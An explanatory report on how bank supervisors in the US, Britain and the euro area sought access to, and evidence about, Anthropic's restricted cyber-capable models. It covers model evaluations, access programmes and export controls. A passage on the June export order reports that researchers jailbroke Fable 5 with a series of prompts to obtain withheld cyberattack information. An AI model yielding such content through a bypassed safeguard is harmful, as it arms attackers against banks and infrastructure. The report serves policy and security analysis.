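# Can financial and other supervisory regulators evaluate frontier AI models they are not permitted to access?

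## Bank supervision, model testing and the three purposes of access

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers normally sell access to these models to anyone who pays. On 7 April 2026 the US developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to put on general sale because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. US officials warned the heads of the largest banks about it that month. In July the Federal Reserve, which is the US central bank and helps supervise those banks, was still asking for access. Authorities in other countries also had to decide what to tell banks about a model that few people could use.

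In this dispute, "access" has referred to several different permissions. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what bank supervisors do and how AI models are tested.

### What a bank supervisor does

A supervisor is a public authority that checks whether individual firms, such as banks, operate safely and can require them to change. Many supervisors are part of central banks, so the two jobs are easy to confuse. A central bank sets interest rates, issues money, lends to banks in an emergency and often runs the systems banks use to pay one another. Telling a particular bank that its backup procedures are inadequate is ordinary supervisory work, not central banking. The Federal Reserve does both jobs, and shares the supervision of US banks with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. In Canada, the bank supervisor and the central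 bank are separate bodies.

A bank supervisor's main tool is the examination, an inspection of a bank's records, controls and systems that ends in findings the bank must answer. Teams of examiners monitor each of the largest US banks all year and carry out a series of examinations on particular subjects. An examination on cybersecurity would typically start with a request for an inventory of the bank's systems, its policy on software updates, the results of its own intrusion tests, internal audit reports, and minutes of board briefings on these subjects. The examiners read the material, interview the staff responsible and check samples. For example, if the bank's policy requires it to install critical patches (corrections to software flaws) within 30 days, they check when some of those patches were installed.

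The examiners then discuss their findings with the bank's managers and put their conclusions in writing. In the United States, they can issue a formal finding, called a matter requiring attention, for a weakness that the bank must correct. The bank responds with a plan and deadlines and makes the corrections, which the examiners check before closing the finding. A bank that stalls risks an enforcement order or a fine. Most of this stays confidential between the bank and its supervisor.

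Examiners test the bank throughout, and nothing in the routine calls for them to run an AI model that belongs to a company outside the banking system. But many of their findings depend on a judgment about outside threats. A 30-day deadline for a patch may be sensible if attackers need months to turn a published flaw into a working attack, but too long if a model can do it overnight. To tell a bank that its deadline should be shorter, an examiner needs some reason to believe a model can work that fast.

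### What a model evaluation is

Those grounds could come from a model evaluation, which is a structured test, run on the model itself, of what it can do or tends to do. The evaluator sets tasks with checkable outcomes, connects the model to the tools it needs, limits its time and spending, runs it many times and scores the results.

Anthropic's own researchers ran several such tests before the announcement. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe one that used about a thousand open-source software projects. Each model tried to crash the programs from roughly 7,000 entry points, and the researchers graded the worst crash on a five-step scale, where the top step meant complete control of what the program does next. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model at the time, got as far as the third step, once. Mythos Preview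 reached the top step on ten separate targets, all of them fully patched. In another test, on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit (a way to attack through a flaw) twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

Because the model scored near the maximum on existing benchmarks, the team also had it look for previously unknown flaws. They placed a program and its source code in a container with no internet access and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to test for suspected flaws, and wrote a report with a demonstration. Another copy of the model then discarded reports that were true but trivial.

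The result of such a test depends a good deal on the evaluator's budget and choice of target. Mythos Preview found its most serious flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in a thousand runs costing just under $20,000 in total. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which one it would be. An evaluator with a budget for ten runs might well have reported that OpenBSD was safe. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on errors in how programs handle memory, partly because such errors are easy to verify and partly because the team knew them well. Those are good reasons for a research team, but a bank supervisor might have preferred to test the model on payment software.

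Someone who reads the developer's report sees the results of these choices but cannot change them or check every claim. When Carlini and colleagues wrote, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so the team withheld the details and acknowledged that this made some claims hard to verify. They instead published cryptographic hashes of the withheld documents, which will let anyone confirm, once Anthropic releases a document, that the company held it in April. Until then, readers cannot use the hashes to check whether the contents are correct.

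The company's figures also changed as it checked more cases. In April, human experts had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reports that reviewers had assessed 1,752 open-source flaws that the model rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% of these to be real and 62.4% to be high or critical. The samples differ, so the later figure does not refute the earlier one, but a reader who had only the April figure would have expected reviewers to agree with the model's ratings more often.

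A public body can run its own tests if the developer lets it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, did so with Mythos Preview and published the results as *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. For a bank supervisor, AISI's report is still second-hand evidence, meaning knowledge of a model that comes from the developer, another evaluator or a supervised firm. In this case the source is another evaluator rather than the company selling the model.

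### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, that the new model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without exposing it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's rights to complete control of the machine.

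The user's expertise turned out to matter little. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for a way to take over a remote machine and had a complete working exploit the next morning. The researchers had not trained the model specifically for this. They attribute the skill to general progress in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and if they are right, other developers' models should acquire it too. Anthropic said in June that it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

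*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then assemble those blocks into a complete attack. This was a main reason Anthropic limited access to the model. Its limited-access programme, Project Glasswing, gave selected organisations defensive access, meaning permission to use the model to find flaws in their own systems. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits to pay for the work.

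Reports of how many organisations took part range from about 40 to more than 200, and Anthropic's own announcements explain most of the variation. At launch, Anthropic named 11 partners besides itself: one bank, JPMorganChase; the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. It said that over 40 other organisations also had access. The figure of 40 counts only this unnamed group. The two groups together total a little over 50, which Anthropic later rounded to "roughly 50".

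On 2 June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Anthropic was extending the programme to approximately 150 new organisations, bringing the total to about 200. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) gives the same total. A week later, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) put the expansion at "more than 200 companies and governments", a number that fits the whole membership better than the June intake. Bloomberg reported that the new organisations were in 15 countries, while Anthropic said more than 15; both figures cover only the June group. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could start, so not all 150 had access on 2 June.

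Anthropic declined to name the newcomers but said they came from fields including power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and that many were software suppliers. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access. Axios reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for a place.

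The stated test for admission was that a successful attack on the organisation's code "could be catastrophic". For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A large bank can pass the test, and a central bank might pass it as the operator of a payment system, but supervising banks does not count towards it. The June announcement's promise to prioritise "safety testers" in later rounds, alongside infrastructure providers and maintainers of open-source software, was the closest it came to recognising any other need.

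### Three purposes of access

A financial authority may ask for a model like Mythos Preview to protect its own systems, which is defensive access. Supervisors hold confidential data about every bank they oversee, and some central banks run payment systems that are attractive targets for hackers. They can use the model to find flaws in their systems, as any other large organisation would.

The authority may instead want the banks it supervises to have defensive access, so that they can use the model to find security flaws in their software before criminals do. It can argue for this without having its own account.

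Evaluation access is permission to test a model's capabilities and its safeguards, meaning the training and filters that make it refuse or block harmful requests. The evaluator must be able to choose the tasks and repeat them. For many questions the evaluator also needs the safeguards switched off, because a failed attack with the filters on may show only that the filters worked.

A service that Anthropic introduced in August shows how much these differ. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that business customers can have Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scan code they own. They receive a list of flaws, each with a type, a severity, a level of confidence and a suggested fix, but they cannot put questions to the model. Anthropic designed the service this way because it reasoned that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user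 can steer the model directly.

Suppose a bank uses this service to scan its payment software and fixes the flaws it finds. The bank is safer, but it does not know how quickly the same model could break into a network like its own, because it had no way to test this. A supervisor who reads the scan results during an examination learns about that bank's code. If the supervisor also buys the service to scan and repair its own databases, any flaws in the banks' systems remain. A supervisor with full evaluation access could measure how far the model gets through a simulated bank network, but that test would not fix any code at a real bank.

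The purposes overlap a little. Glasswing partners who worked with Mythos Preview directly also learned something about it. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of the browser while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. That is informative, but a proper evaluation would have tested both models on the same version. Anthropic also reported in May that the model had helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, but a supervisor would learn nothing from this about what a criminal could do with the same model.

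### Where Mythos-class models stand in December 2026

Newer models have since replaced Mythos Preview, and access is less tightly rationed. On 9 June Anthropic launched one new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that route requests about hacking to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, went to Glasswing partners. Three days later the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and service resumed the next day.

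The current versions date from 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that they too are one underlying model, with Fable open to all users and Mythos available on application. Applicants who do security work go through a scheme that Anthropic reorganised in October. *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes its three tiers, and existing Glasswing members move into the highest.

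| Route | Who can use it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Any paying customer | General use; flagged cybersecurity requests go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 by default |
| Code scans with Mythos 5 | Business customers on Enterprise plans | Findings and suggested fixes for the customer's own code, with no direct use of Mythos |
| Mythos 5.2, Defense Access | Security teams and individual researchers | Incident response, malware analysis and checking of flaws; Anthropic aims to decide in two days |
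| Mythos 5.2, Red Team Access | Organisations with staff who test defences by attacking them, including government teams | Authorised attacks and exploit development, for up to 75 users |
| Mythos 5.2, Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems, such as interbank transfer infrastructure | The highest-risk authorised testing, for up to 25 users; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |

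Defensive access has therefore become much easier for banks and authorities to get. A bank's security team that had no chance of getting a Glasswing place in April can now apply and expect an answer within days.

Access for evaluation has eased less. Any supervisor can subscribe to Fable 5.2 and learn a lot about its general abilities, but testing its hacking skill would in part measure Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own results reflect this, since the cybersecurity scores listed for the new model in the performance table of *Claude Fable 5.2* are those of Mythos 5.2. The verification scheme does offer Mythos 5.2, and a central bank's intrusion testers might well qualify for Red Team Access. But standard approval covers security work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, and Anthropic describes none of the tiers as a means of evaluating the model. Under that approval, the testers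 could not use the model on a supervised bank's network. It is unclear whether a mock bank network built by the supervisor for testing would count as its own infrastructure.

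## How the Federal Reserve came to warn about a model it could not use

In April, an organisation could use Mythos Preview only if Anthropic admitted it to Project Glasswing. Several federal agencies had cut ties with Anthropic only weeks earlier, and it was unclear whether they could accept the model even if the company offered it.

### The government's dispute with Anthropic

The trouble began when the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the company's technology could be used, according to Semafor's *US Treasury seeks access to Anthropic's Mythos model*. Such a designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its contracts.

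The dispute soon reached the civilian departments. CryptoSlate, a cryptocurrency news site, gives the dates. On 2 March the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services moved to stop using Anthropic's products at the president's direction. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that his department was ending all use of them. A week later the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for agencies across the government, terminated its Anthropic contract. On 8 April, the day after the announcement of Mythos Preview, a federal appeals court declined to block the Pentagon's measure while the lawsuit continued.

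It is unclear how far any of this bound the Federal Reserve. The Fed funds itself and buys its own technology, so the loss of a government-wide contract would not have stopped it from signing a separate one. A presidential directive is harder to ignore, even for a legally independent agency. The Fed's later remarks suggest that its leaders did not think they could decide for themselves whether to use the model.

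### The meeting of 7 April

Anthropic had briefed senior US officials on what the model could do before the announcement, according to RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks*, which carries reporting by Reuters. The company had also consulted the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) about its plan to give selected institutions supervised access. CISA helps protect civilian federal networks and critical infrastructure.

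On the day of the announcement, a Tuesday, Bessent and the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, held a meeting at Treasury headquarters with the heads of five large banks: Citigroup, Wells Fargo, Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and Bank of America. Most of the big banks' chiefs were already in Washington for other meetings when the invitations went out. CBS News' *Fed Chair Jerome Powell, Treasury's Bessent and top bank CEOs met* confirmed from its own sources that Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase was also invited but could not attend.

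Dimon's bank was the only one Anthropic had named as a Glasswing partner. The five chief executives who did attend ran banks that, judging by the published list, could not use the model. Outlook Business' *US Authorities Urge Wall Street Banks to Test Anthropic Mythos AI* names Goldman Sachs as another bank with access, which is possible because Anthropic left more than 40 participants unnamed.

Accounts of the message differ slightly. One Reuters source said the aim was to make sure that banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were defending their systems. Outlook Business reported that Bessent and Powell urged the banks to test the model themselves to find security flaws. Banks could act on the first message with their existing staff and tools, but they needed access from Anthropic to test the model. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, later acknowledged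 this difficulty, saying that "banks of all sizes" had expressed concern about access, in remarks quoted by GARP (2026), an association of financial risk managers.

Neither Treasury nor the Fed published an account of the meeting. The Fed declined to comment when Reuters asked, and Treasury did not immediately respond, so the first news stories relied on unnamed sources. Bowman later acknowledged the meeting in public remarks and described such discussions as "extremely beneficial". But Ovais Rehman Shah, a graduate student at Cornell Law School, points out in *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, published in the Yale Journal on Regulation, that the meeting itself produced no rules or written record.

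Shah thinks this puts the banks at legal risk. Directors of companies incorporated in Delaware, which include many large US companies, can be personally liable if they ignore a clear warning about a central risk. Publicly traded companies must also disclose material cybersecurity risks to investors. If one of the five banks suffers a serious attack, a court may have to decide whether its directors responded properly to a warning that nobody wrote down. As Shah concedes, no court has yet ruled on anything similar, so any estimate of the legal risk is a guess. Shah proposes that regulators send banks a confidential written summary after any such meeting.

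The lack of a text also makes it harder for supervisors to check what banks did about the warning. An examiner can ask for Citigroup's board minutes, but has no official statement of Bessent and Powell's requests to compare them with.

The evidence behind the warning is also hard to trace. CryptoSlate argued that the official alarm rested on Anthropic's own materials, and Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* observed that the regulators' caution echoed the company's. This fits the timing of the meeting, which took place on the day Anthropic published its results, before outside experts could examine them. Shah also complains that the factual basis of the private briefing remains undocumented and that the banks therefore cannot verify the grounds for the warning.

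None of this means that the officials were wrong to act. Anthropic gave up revenue by declining to sell its best product, which lends its warning some credibility, although it also gained a great deal of publicity. Telling banks to strengthen their defences would have done little harm if the claims had turned out to be exaggerated. Second-hand evidence can justify a general warning, though a finding against a particular bank would need stronger evidence.

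### Treasury's request and the payment system

The following week, Semafor reported that Treasury itself was seeking access to Mythos to look for the vulnerabilities the model might exploit. About six weeks earlier, Bessent had announced that the department was giving up Anthropic's products. The two sides had kept talking despite the Pentagon dispute.

Bessent was worried partly about payments. Mueller (2026) reported in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* that advanced models had heightened banks' fears of an outage that would make it harder for them to send money. Payment rails are the systems that carry money between banks, and the Fed runs several of them.

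The largest payments go through Fedwire. When one bank pays another, the Fed subtracts the sum from the first bank's account at the Fed and adds it to the second's. The second bank may be counting on that money to make its own payments the same afternoon. If an attacker shut Fedwire down for several hours, a bank with ample funds could miss its payments because it could not move the money, and the banks waiting for those funds might then miss theirs. The Fed therefore had a reason to want Mythos to help protect Fedwire, separate from its work examining banks.

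President Trump had nominated Kevin Warsh to succeed Powell as Fed chair. At his confirmation hearing on 21 April, Warsh told senators that the Fed should be forward-looking about models like Mythos, according to FedScoop's *Fed needs to be proactive on cyber risks from AI models*.

In May Bessent said, "The AI companies are working with us," in an interview covered by Fox News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent warns Americans about AI-driven bank account hacks*. He also said he expected other developers to match the previous month's "step change." But working with the government can mean anything from a briefing to a full account, and Treasury does not appear to have announced that it received the model.

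### Agencies wait for the White House

Agencies other than Treasury and the Fed also had difficulty. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 10 June, in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*, that technology leaders at federal agencies had no clear direction from the White House on how to get Mythos or use it on their networks.

The president had told departments to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon still classed the company as a risk. Meanwhile, the Treasury secretary was warning banks about what Anthropic's new model could do and asking for it himself. Officials who signed up to use it might be defying the directive, but holding back might leave serious flaws in their agencies' systems for someone else to find.

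Trump signed an executive order on AI in early June. Bessent defended it to Senator Mark Warner as "a very good balance between innovation and safety", FedScoop reported. The complaints that Kelley and DiMolfetta described appeared after the signing, so the order evidently had not given agencies the information they needed.

CISA discussed the access programme with Anthropic before the launch, but that does not show that its staff could use the model. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the Food and Drug Administration, was among the departments that dropped Anthropic in March, so the main federal health regulators started from the same position as Treasury. There is no public sign that securities or energy regulators had access. This is weak evidence that they lacked it, because Anthropic kept most of Glasswing's members secret and an agency may prefer not to disclose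 which tools it uses to find its own weaknesses.

### The export controls of June

Until June, the government influenced Mythos mainly through its own agencies' use of it. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, three days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an export-control directive ordering it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) noted that this included the company's own foreign employees.

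An export rule can apply to people inside the United States because US law generally treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, so Americans lost access to both models too.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. The company reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a small number of minor flaws that were already known. It said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

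In a press report, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Nolan (2026) relayed accounts that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with senior officials the day before the order. Amazon's researchers had reportedly used a series of prompts to get information about cyberattacks that the model should have withheld. Officials were reportedly also concerned about unauthorised access from China.

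Anthropic complied but objected that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify recalling a model already deployed to hundreds of millions of users, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026). The company said that no developer could release a new frontier model if the government applied the same standard to everyone. This argument is persuasive if the demonstration Anthropic saw was the government's whole case, but the letter gave no details, so the company could not know whether it was.

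Officials relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported the first release, to a limited group of US companies. Two days later, *Anthropic Gets Greenlight From US to Restore Mythos Access* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that Anthropic could restore some access after resolving the White House's concerns. The government withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, after what *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review* (Ticong, 2026) called a cyber review. Fable 5 returned with additional safeguards, according to *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger* (Crosman, 2026).

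Reporters attributed these decisions to the White House, while Anthropic said only that the original order came from "the US government". The Commerce Department probably handled the paperwork, since it normally administers export controls on commercial technology.

The controls do not explain why the Fed lacked access to Mythos Preview. They covered only the two newer models, and Anthropic said on 12 June that access to all its other models would continue.

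### Warsh's testimony in July

On 15 July, about seven weeks after becoming chairman, Warsh testified at the Senate Banking Committee's routine hearing on monetary policy. The committee's notice, *The Semiannual Monetary Policy Report to the Congress* (2026), listed him as the only witness. He said little on several subjects. *Fed chair Warsh sidesteps Senate questions on inflation, AI, contact with Trump* (Rugaber, 2026) reported that he avoided saying how AI would affect inflation.

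Warsh was more forthcoming about Mythos. International Business Times' *The Fed Sought Early Access To Anthropic's Mythos To Address Its Capabilities* (2026), relaying a CNBC story of 21 July, reports that he told lawmakers the Fed had been seeking access to Mythos and other frontier models. The Fed wanted to find and fix vulnerabilities in its own systems and in those connected to the wider financial sector. "We are not the deciders as to who has access," Warsh said, but he added that he had "not been shy" in giving "authorities" his views.

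More than 14 weeks had passed since Powell and Bessent warned the banks. In that time Anthropic had expanded Glasswing to about 200 organisations.

Warsh's use of "authorities" suggests that he thought the government was at least part of the obstacle. Who the "deciders" were depends on the date and the model.

| Period in 2026 | Model | Who controlled access |
|---|---|---|
| From 7 April | Mythos Preview | Anthropic chose the participants. Federal agencies also had to reckon with the president's directive and, into June, a lack of guidance from the White House |
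| 9 to 12 June | Mythos 5 | Anthropic, which offered it to Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | The government barred foreign nationals, and Anthropic suspended service for everyone |
| 26 to 30 June | Mythos 5 | The government approved access for some US companies |
| From 1 July | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Anthropic again, after the White House cleared both models |

So when Warsh testified, no export control kept the Fed from using any Anthropic model. Either Anthropic had not admitted the Fed to the programme or someone in the government had not agreed to it, and it is unclear from the public evidence which was the case. If Anthropic was the obstacle, the Fed needed a stronger case for joining, but Anthropic's willingness would not have helped if the White House was the obstacle.

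Nothing public since July shows that the Fed has gained access. International Business Times wrote on 22 July that the Fed had gone "at least three months" without the model. Its headline, that the Fed "Didn't Get It For Months", could suggest that the Fed eventually got access, but the latest direct evidence is Warsh's testimony that the Fed was asking for it.

Warsh spoke about AI again in San Francisco on 16 November. Pringle (2026), in *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*, quotes the chairman as saying that the technology also empowers "bad actors" and that the Fed was thinking especially about critical infrastructure. Fed staff had begun to generate scenarios with "stylized, model-based frameworks". Warsh described possible outcomes including a productivity boom, higher unemployment, and a slowdown if AI disappoints investors, and economists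 can construct scenarios like these without running Mythos.

The Fed may have obtained a Mythos model since July without announcing it. It operates payment systems, so it would be a natural applicant for the top tier of Anthropic's verification scheme.

### Whether the Fed could evaluate the model

The Fed warned banks about a model it could not test because it had no access, as common accounts say. But Warsh described wanting access for defensive purposes, and there is no public evidence that the Fed asked to measure the model's capabilities or safeguards and was refused.

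Defensive access to Mythos would also have partly answered the evaluation question for the payment system. The Fed owns Fedwire's software and could have used Mythos to search it for vulnerabilities. If Mythos had found a way in, the Fed would have learned both that Fedwire was vulnerable and that the model could find the weakness. If Mythos had found nothing, the result would have been harder to interpret, since Anthropic needed a thousand runs to find the most serious flaw it found in OpenBSD. Either way, the search would have covered only Fedwire and not the networks of commercial banks.

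Warsh's mention of systems connected to the wider financial sector complicates this a little. He may have meant the links between banks and the Fed, which the Fed could examine at its own end. If he meant the banks' internal systems, the Fed would have needed the banks' cooperation before examining them with an AI model, and the work would have been closer to supervision.

The Fed's supervisors had not settled on a method. Bowman said that as the Fed learned more about Mythos and the models that would follow, it would "continue to consider effective supervisory approaches". That leaves open whether examiners would ever test a model themselves or would rely on tests by others.

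The federal government had at least some first-hand knowledge of a Mythos-class model a month before Warsh testified. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said that it had worked with the US government, AISI and private organisations to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, for thousands of hours in total. The statement does not name the US agency involved, but an obvious candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's unit for testing frontier models. The tests concerned Fable 5 rather than Mythos Preview, and it is not publicly known whether any of what the government learned reached the Fed's bank examiners.

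## Supervisors outside the United States: Britain, the euro area and Canada

The Federal Reserve had to persuade Anthropic, and perhaps the White House, to let it use Mythos Preview. Supervisors in London, Frankfurt and Ottawa depended on the same two parties, but from abroad. Authorities in all three places were looking into the model within about a week of its announcement. They told banks broadly the same thing, that attacks would come faster and so banks had to fix flaws faster. The authorities differed in the evidence they had for this message and in the tools their banks had for acting on it.

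### Britain

AISI had tested Mythos Preview by mid-April, so British ministers could draw on their own government's results. On 15 April the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, told businesses in an open letter that the model was "substantially more capable at cyber offense" than any AISI had tested before, according to a Reuters story published by Insurance Journal, *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026).

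The Bank of England, which supervises British banks, chose to raise Mythos in existing forums. A Bloomberg story of 13 April, carried in Insurance Journal as *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic's Mythos With Banks* (2026), reported that the model would be on the agenda of the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, where financial firms and authorities prepare for disruptions, and of the group's AI taskforce. The Treasury, the Financial Conduct Authority and the National Cyber Security Centre would also attend. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, said that week that central banks and regulators had to understand the model's implications quickly.

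A British bank could learn from AISI's results how dangerous the model was, but not where the vulnerabilities in its own payment software were. To find those, it needed defensive access. On 29 May, more than seven weeks after the announcement, Bailey said that British banks still did not have it. He told Bloomberg TV that Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis, but that the matter had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration", as quoted in Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says* (2026).

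Other reporting supports Bailey's explanation. In early May, The Next Web's *Europe's finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks* (2026) reported that the White House had spent several weeks blocking Anthropic's proposal to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos. The administration reportedly feared misuse and thought that the secure facilities, access controls and monitoring needed for a larger group did not yet exist. Meanwhile, the US National Security Agency was using Mythos.

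The White House had not yet placed export controls on any Anthropic model, so it is unclear what legal power, if any, supported its objection. Anthropic evidently had less freedom to choose Glasswing's members that spring than its announcements suggested.

Anthropic expanded Glasswing four days after Bailey's interview, but this did little to help the large British banks. Anthropic may not have chosen them, or they may still have been completing its security checks on 12 June, when the US export-control order interrupted access to Mythos 5. The order came too late to explain the delay Bailey described in May, but it probably prolonged it. US organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5, as Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations* (2026) reported on 27 June.

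Foreign applicants were still not on an equal footing after the controls formally ended on 30 June. An Anthropic spokesperson said in mid-July, in a report carried by Euronext, that the company had begun to roll out Mythos 5 outside the United States and was still coordinating with the US government to expand access. The US government therefore still had some influence over which foreign organisations could use the model.

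The same report gives the latest clear account of British banks' access to Mythos. A government adviser on AI said that very few banks in Britain had the model, mainly the UK operations of US lenders. The week before, the chief executive of one of the largest British banks had said that big domestic lenders had no timeline for getting it. The Bank of England also supervises the US lenders' UK operations and could have asked them what Mythos had found, but it would have learned little from their answers about the software of a British high-street bank.

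OpenAI had by then offered an alternative. In the first days of June it made GPT-5.5 Cyber, its own restricted model for security work, available to nine major UK banks. National Technology News' *OpenAI opens cyber AI model to major UK banks* names Lloyds, HSBC and Nationwide among them, and says NatWest and Santander already had access under existing agreements. Cyber Daily's *Japanese and UK banks look to OpenAI as Anthropic denies Mythos access* (2026) reports that access was offered, not that it had begun, so some of the nine may have started later.

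A bank with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber could look for flaws in its own code without waiting for access to Anthropic's Mythos, but the two models might not find the same flaws. If GPT-5.5 Cyber found nothing in a payment system, the bank would still not know whether another model could break in.

The export order also seems to have affected how British regulators talked about AI. *UK financial regulators' tone shifts on AI after frontier models access shock* (Figueiredo, 2026) observed on 1 July that officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority were now asking whether existing rules could handle increasingly autonomous systems and growing cyber risks. The timing is consistent with such an effect, although the regulators had other reasons for concern, including the launch of a newer model that same month. Bailey again called for a more cooperative approach from the United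 States in his Mansion House speech, the governor's annual address to London's financial district.

None of these reports indicates that the Bank of England had access to Mythos, either to protect its payment systems or to test the model. Britain still relied on AISI for first-hand knowledge, and AISI helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. But an insider said in September that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

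### The euro area's supervisors

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, which numbered 110 in July. National authorities such as Germany's Bundesbank help with this work and oversee smaller banks. In April, none of these supervisors could call on an EU body that had tested Mythos Preview.

On 15 April a source told Reuters that ECB supervisors intended to ask banks how well prepared they were, through their regular contacts with bank staff. The ECB had not scheduled a special meeting with top management like the one held in Washington. By the end of the month, the supervisors were questioning the banks. They had to judge the answers without having seen for themselves what the model could do, and the banks had no more experience with it than the supervisors had.

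Bundesbank officials said publicly that this was unsatisfactory. The bank's president, Joachim Nagel, argued on 21 April that all relevant institutions should have the technology "to avoid competitive distortions", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). His concern was partly commercial, since a US bank that could repair its systems with Mythos would have an advantage over a German competitor that could not.

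Michael Theurer, the Bundesbank's chief supervisor, made a more practical argument in a Reuters interview on 29 April (Canepa, *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says*). He said his meetings with banks had shown that they were well aware of the threat, but that without the model they could not "test which vulnerabilities it is capable of identifying". He wanted the European Commission and European governments to officially ask Anthropic, "or rather the United States", for access. Theurer had evidently concluded, a month before Bailey's interview, that the decision lay at least partly with Washington. He also warned that companies without the technology could come to depend on help from the state.

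Nagel and Theurer both asked for defensive access for banks. Neither is quoted as asking for the Bundesbank's own examiners to test the model. Such a test would have helped them judge how much better prepared a bank needed to be, which the banks could not tell them.

The ECB's fullest public statement came on 13 May from Frank Elderson, vice-chair of its Supervisory Board, in an interview published as *Market fragmentation is banks' real constraint* (2026). Elderson called Mythos Preview "a game-changer in cybersecurity" because, he said, it could find and exploit flaws by itself at unprecedented speed, combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, and work backwards from a patch to the flaw the patch fixes. A published patch shows attackers which code has changed, so banks that install it late are exposed.

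Elderson said he made this assessment "on the basis of our current understanding" and did not mention any test by the ECB. Its first two points were already in Anthropic's April announcement. He confirmed that euro-area banks had no access to the model, but added that this was "not an excuse for inaction". He said banks should search for weaknesses with the AI tools they had and immediately fix flaws that they would once have left for a later update.

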